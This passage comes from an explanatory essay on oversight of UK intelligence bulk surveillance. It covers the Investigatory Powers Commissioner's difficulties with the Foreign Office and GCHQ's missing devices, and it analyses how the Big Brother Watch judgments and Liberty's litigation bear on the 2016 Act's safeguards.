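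No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. Leveson reviewed the matter personally, decided that the Foreign Secretary was wrong, and asked the next Foreign Secretary to reconsider. He also made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure, and the documents arrived in September.

The applications were for authorisations under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allow MI6 and GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. These authorisations do not need a Commissioner's approval, so IPCO was trying to check decisions that ministers had already put into effect, and getting the papers took about ten months. A Commissioner reviewing a bulk warrant is in a much stronger position because they can withhold approval until a missing document arrives. But they have to know that the document exists, and IPCO knew which papers to ask the Foreign Office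 for only because it had seen them mentioned in the applications.

GCHQ's missing storage devices are a different kind of failure, because the problem arises after a Commissioner has approved the collection of data. In 2023 IPCO asked both MI5 and GCHQ to check their records of removable media, such as USB sticks and laptops. Both were missing a considerable number of devices, some of which might have held top secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed a past lack of robust systems for tracking which devices the agencies had issued and which ones staff had returned.

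Martin reports that by the time of IPCO's report for 2025, GCHQ estimated the number of missing devices to be "in the thousands". Some of the devices may contain data obtained under the 2016 Act. IPCO was "very concerned" and found that GCHQ still did not know clearly enough how many devices were missing, where they were or whether it could recover them. A GCHQ spokesperson said that the problem was poor record-keeping and that the agency had acted on all of IPCO's recommendations. IPCO did not allege that any device had reached an adversary.

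Even a careful review of an application will not stop someone from losing a memory stick, but the loss becomes relevant to proportionality at the next renewal. IPCO had been pursuing the matter since 2023, and in 2024 Commissioners approved every application for bulk interception and bulk equipment interference. They may have questioned GCHQ about the devices and accepted that encryption reduced the risk. IPCO would have counted any such questions among the 93 requests for clarification it reported for all powers together.

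## What the Big Brother Watch judgments require

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on British bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, first in 2018 and then in 2021. Both judgments concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, under which ministers alone signed the warrants, so neither decided whether the double lock is lawful. But the second judgment set standards for bulk interception in every country the court covers, and British judges have since measured the 2016 Act against them.

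The case began after Snowden's leaks, when campaign groups and journalists, including Big Brother Watch, Amnesty International and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, complained that GCHQ had probably intercepted their messages. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, and Article 10, which protects freedom of expression and, with it, journalists' sources.

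### The 2018 ruling

A Chamber of seven judges gave the first judgment on 13 September 2018. A majority held that bulk interception under the 2000 Act breached Article 8 because there was too little oversight of how GCHQ chose cables and search terms, and because data about a message had almost none of the protection given to its content. The majority also found a breach of Article 10, because no published rule limited searches for journalists' confidential material to cases of overriding public interest.

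A separate power to obtain communications data from telephone and internet companies also breached both articles. In a British case, the government had already conceded that the law replacing this power was inconsistent with EU law. Like the old law, the new one did not limit access to cases of serious crime or require a court or independent body to review requests first.

The Chamber did not count the lack of independent authorisation as a fault. It called a judge's prior approval an important safeguard but not a necessary one. Russian law, for example, required such approval, but the court still found Russian surveillance open to abuse in *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015). The Chamber looked instead at how the whole British system worked, including the checks made after a warrant was signed. Judges Koskelo and Turković disagreed and wanted the executive to justify surveillance to an independent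 judge beforehand and to account for its search criteria.

### The 2021 ruling

The applicants asked the European Court of Human Rights for a rehearing before its Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges. The Grand Chamber's judgment of 25 May 2021, *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), is final. The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. They noted that Anderson, after studying secret material, had found no alternative that could replace the power. States therefore have wide discretion over whether to run such a regime, but less over how they run it.

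The court described bulk interception as a four-stage process. A service copies traffic and holds it for a time, then applies selectors to it. Analysts examine what the selectors pick out, and the service keeps, uses or shares the results. The interference grows as the process goes on. It is slight if GCHQ copies a student's email and discards it a second later, but much greater if an analyst reads the email.

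The court therefore required end-to-end safeguards. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset. The operation must also have independent supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards. The authorising body need not be a court, but it must know the purpose of the interception and which cables or routes the intelligence service is likely to tap.

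In judging a regime, the court asks whether domestic law clearly defines eight matters:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. when a service may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. how the service selects, examines and uses material;
5. the precautions it takes when passing material to others;
6. how long interception may last, how long the service may store material and when it must destroy it;
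7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about breaches;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and with what powers.

The court weighs these matters together, so a strong safeguard can sometimes make up for a weak one. Wide grounds for interception, for example, may be acceptable if the other protections are good enough.

All 17 judges found that the 2000 Act breached Article 8. They identified three fundamental deficiencies:

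- A minister authorised the interception, and no body independent of the executive had to agree.
- The application for a warrant did not identify the categories of selectors, so nobody could assess them at that point.
- Selectors linked to identifiable people, such as an email address, did not need prior internal authorisation. Analysts recorded their reasons, which an outside Commissioner could inspect later, but no second person had to check them first.

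Ministers issued a certificate with each warrant describing what analysts could examine, but the court did not consider terms as general as intelligence on terrorism a meaningful restriction. The judges thought well of the outside Commissioner and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but held that neither could make up for the three deficiencies.

The court was also unanimous that bulk interception had breached Article 10, and that the power to obtain data from companies had breached both articles. It ruled by 12 votes to 5 that British requests for material intercepted by foreign agencies were lawful. The five dissenters thought these requests needed independent authorisation as well. One of them, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, imagined one Londoner messaging another on Twitter through a server in the United States. GCHQ would need independent authorisation to intercept the message as it left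 Britain, but not to receive a copy from the US National Security Agency.

Three of the dissenters, Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, also objected to weighing the safeguards together. They would have treated each safeguard as a minimum requirement, so that a state lacking even one would breach Article 8 however good the rest of its system was.

### Liberty's case against the 2016 Act

Liberty began its challenge to the 2016 Act in February 2017, before either Strasbourg judgment. The High Court ruled on 29 July 2019 that the provisions it considered were compatible with Articles 8 and 10, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Liberty v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Liberty was holding back part of its argument until the Grand Chamber gave judgment. In June 2022 the High Court decided the remaining points of EU law and upheld Liberty's challenge in one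 narrow respect.

On appeal, Liberty could rely on the Grand Chamber's reasoning. In *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the challenged provisions complied with the Convention, except that the rules on sharing bulk personal datasets with foreign authorities did not appear in any statute, code or published policy. The court thought the safeguards themselves adequate, so the government could fix the defect by publishing them. It also sent one question about journalists' material that the agencies obtain by bulk hacking back to the High Court.

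The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe supervises how states carry out final judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, according to the Court's press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). A British court cannot settle whether the United Kingdom has done enough to comply with the 2021 judgment, but a new applicant could ask the European Court to examine the 2016 Act itself.

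### Is approval the same as authorisation?

The double lock was designed to fill the first gap by requiring a Judicial Commissioner, who is outside the executive, to approve a warrant before it is issued. In a summary of its ruling, the Court of Appeal (2023) counted this prior authorisation among the Act's safeguards.

Critics reply that approving a minister's decision is a lesser task than authorising the interception. In his 2021 opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that a double-lock system does not provide truly judicial authorisation if the judge can overrule the minister only for acting unreasonably. The Convention's tests of necessity and proportionality, he reasoned, are more demanding than a test of unreasonableness. He did not apply this reasoning to the 2016 Act, which was not before the court.

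His objection would be hard to answer if Commissioners used the Wednesbury test, but it is much weaker if they judge proportionality for themselves, the approach set out in their 2018 notice. The Grand Chamber wanted an independent body able to assess necessity and proportionality, but did not require that body to make the first decision. A veto can protect people just as well if the Commissioner is willing to use it. But the notice does not bind the Commissioners, so this part of the defence holds only while they continue to read the Act as they do now.

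A Commissioner also cannot judge proportionality properly knowing only that GCHQ wants "cables to the Middle East". Under the old law, warrants did not name the individual channels within cables that GCHQ would tap. The government told the Strasbourg court that naming them would cause "serious impracticalities and difficulties", and that ministers learned only what sorts of channel were involved. Section 140 of the 2016 Act does not list the choice of cables as a separate matter for the Commissioner to review, but that choice is still part of proportionality.

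The urgent procedure for adding an operational purpose is harder to defend because the Commissioner rules on the change only after it is made. The Grand Chamber wanted independent authorisation earlier, when the authorities define an operation's object and scope.

### Do operational purposes replace categories of selectors?

The government argued in Strasbourg that having to explain selectors in a warrant application would seriously restrict bulk interception. The Grand Chamber accepted that listing every selector might not be feasible, because there are so many and they change so often. It still required the authorisation to identify "at the very least" the types or categories of selectors.

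The 2016 Act requires a warrant to name operational purposes but does not expressly require it to name categories of selectors. Liberty argued that the second deficiency therefore remained. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and held that there were adequate safeguards on the criteria for choosing what to examine.

That conclusion is defensible because operational purposes limit what analysts may search for, and a Commissioner now reviews those purposes. The European Court of Human Rights also judges a regime as a whole, so independent authorisation might compensate for less detail about selectors.

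Liberty's argument is closer to what the Grand Chamber wrote, however. The judges treated the vague certificates and the missing categories of selectors as separate problems. Operational purposes succeeded the certificates, because both describe the subjects that analysts may investigate. A category of selectors describes how they will search, for instance by the telephone numbers of known suspects, the technical traces of malicious software, or a pattern of behaviour. If the purpose is to find terrorists in a particular region, GCHQ might search for 50 known people, or for anyone who buys a new phone every week and calls the same town. The second search could sweep in thousands of strangers, and the Commissioner could not tell from the purpose alone which search GCHQ intended.

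The substitute is weaker still because the agencies name every purpose in most warrants. Commissioners can already ask what kinds of selector an agency plans to use, but requiring every application to include them would give firmer protection.

### Who approves a search for a particular person?

The 2016 Act goes further than the Grand Chamber required for a person known to be in the British Islands, because an agency needs a targeted examination warrant, which is subject to the double lock. Most of the people whom bulk interception is meant to find are abroad. For them, the search must be necessary, proportionate and for an operational purpose, but the Act does not expressly require anyone other than the analyst to check this first.

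The Strasbourg court would accept an internal check, as long as someone separately and objectively verifies the analyst's reasons before the search. It also takes published codes of practice into account, so the government could meet this requirement without amending the Act. Liberty complained that the law did not require such verification, but the Court of Appeal found the safeguards adequate here too.

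Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak thought that even an internal check would be too weak. They wanted a judge to decide, because they doubted that a colleague of the person making the request could be disinterested. They pointed out that a criminal court will often examine targeted interception later at trial, while bulk interception seldom gets that scrutiny. This difference matters less in Britain, where prosecutors generally cannot use intercepted material as evidence.

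Searches of data about messages are exempt from that warrant. The government told the Grand Chamber that analysts might make many thousands of these searches a week, too many for a minister to certify each one. The court did not treat the exemption as decisive and gave more weight to whether there were effective internal and external checks on the choice of selectors. The exemption is therefore easier to justify if a second person approves the selectors.

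### Are the Commissioners independent enough?

The Prime Minister appoints the Judicial Commissioners, and the Home Office funds their work. The arrangements were similar for the old Interception of Communications Commissioner, a part-time official who inspected the agencies. The Prime Minister appointed him and could dismiss him at any time, and a Secretary of State provided his staff. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque thought these arrangements disqualified the old Commissioner, but the Grand Chamber found him independent of the executive.

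Judicial Commissioners have more protection than he had, since the Prime Minister cannot normally remove one mid-term without a vote in Parliament. If the Strasbourg court accepted the old arrangement, it would very probably accept the new one. Renewable terms remain a weakness in principle because a Commissioner who wants another three years needs the Prime Minister's agreement, but a retired judge has little to lose by upsetting a minister. A tight budget is the more realistic danger, because it can reduce the time available for each file even if nobody tries to influence a decision.

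Another possible objection is that the Commissioners both approve warrants and oversee their use, so an inspection that exposes a bad warrant may embarrass the Commissioner who approved it. But a judge who hears nothing after approving a warrant will not know how the agency is using it, which is why Judge Pinto de Albuquerque himself wanted the authorising judge to follow the operation throughout. MI5's false assurances about its data handling show what can go wrong when approval depends on the agency's word.

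### Searches for journalists' material

The Grand Chamber compared a search for a journalist's email address in bulk material to a search of the journalist's home or workplace. If an agency knows that a selector is connected to a journalist, or that it will very probably bring up confidential journalistic material, a judge or other independent body must first decide whether an overriding public interest justifies the search and whether a less intrusive step would be enough. If analysts find such material by accident, they need the same kind of approval to keep it and go on examining it.

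The 2016 Act originally required much less. An agency that kept a journalist's confidential material after examining it had only to inform the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. After the 2021 judgment, the government accepted that this had to change and proposed a remedial order, which allows ministers to amend a statute that breaches the Convention. The Court of Appeal treated the order as if it were already in force and found the amended rules sufficient.

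Since 2024, an agency has normally needed a Commissioner's approval before searching bulk intercepted material in a way that is meant, or highly likely, to reveal confidential journalistic material or a source. That year's amending Act introduced a similar rule for bulk hacking, the subject of the question the Court of Appeal had sent back. As with legally privileged material, the Commissioner makes this decision directly instead of reviewing a minister's.

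Liberty had argued that the order should cover every search term known to be connected to a journalist and should require an overriding public interest. On the first point, the British rule is narrower than the Grand Chamber's. If a reporter has been kidnapped, for example, GCHQ might search for the reporter's number just to find out where the phone was last switched on. The Grand Chamber's rule would cover that search whatever its purpose, while the British rule would apply only if the search was highly likely to reveal confidential material or a source. In most cases the two rules will have the same result, since a working journalist's number will usually bring up confidential contacts. The National Union of Journalists, which had intervened in the case, welcomed the further examination of bulk hacking but told Press Gazette that it was disappointed with other parts of the ruling.

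### How far the reasoning covers the other bulk powers

The Grand Chamber set its end-to-end standard for bulk interception only. Of the other bulk powers, bulk equipment interference (hacking) is the most similar to interception. A service takes data from many devices and then selects and examines some of it, so the intrusion grows as it does with interception. Hacking can also reach photographs and notes that the owner has never sent to anyone. These are strong reasons to apply the same safeguards to hacking, and they cast doubt on the urgent procedure, which allows hacking to begin before a Commissioner decides.

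Bulk acquisition does not reveal what people said, but the Grand Chamber refused to assume that communications data is less intrusive than content. Large amounts of it can show a person's contacts, movements and browsing habits. The court treated bulk interception differently from targeted surveillance partly because states mostly aim it at people abroad, whom they often cannot monitor by other means. That reason does little to justify a power to collect the call records of everyone in Britain, so bulk acquisition arguably needs stricter safeguards than interception does.

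The comparison is weakest for bulk personal datasets because the warrant does not cover obtaining them, so a Commissioner may have no say over their collection. But the Strasbourg court has long held that merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with their Article 8 rights, so protection is still needed after collection.

The Court of Appeal ruled before Parliament created Part 7A, the lighter regime for less private datasets. The Grand Chamber's view that safeguards should increase with the degree of intrusion gives that regime some support. The difficulty comes when an intelligence service combines many such datasets, because together they could show where a person lives, works and worships and who their friends are, even if nobody would expect much privacy in any one of them.
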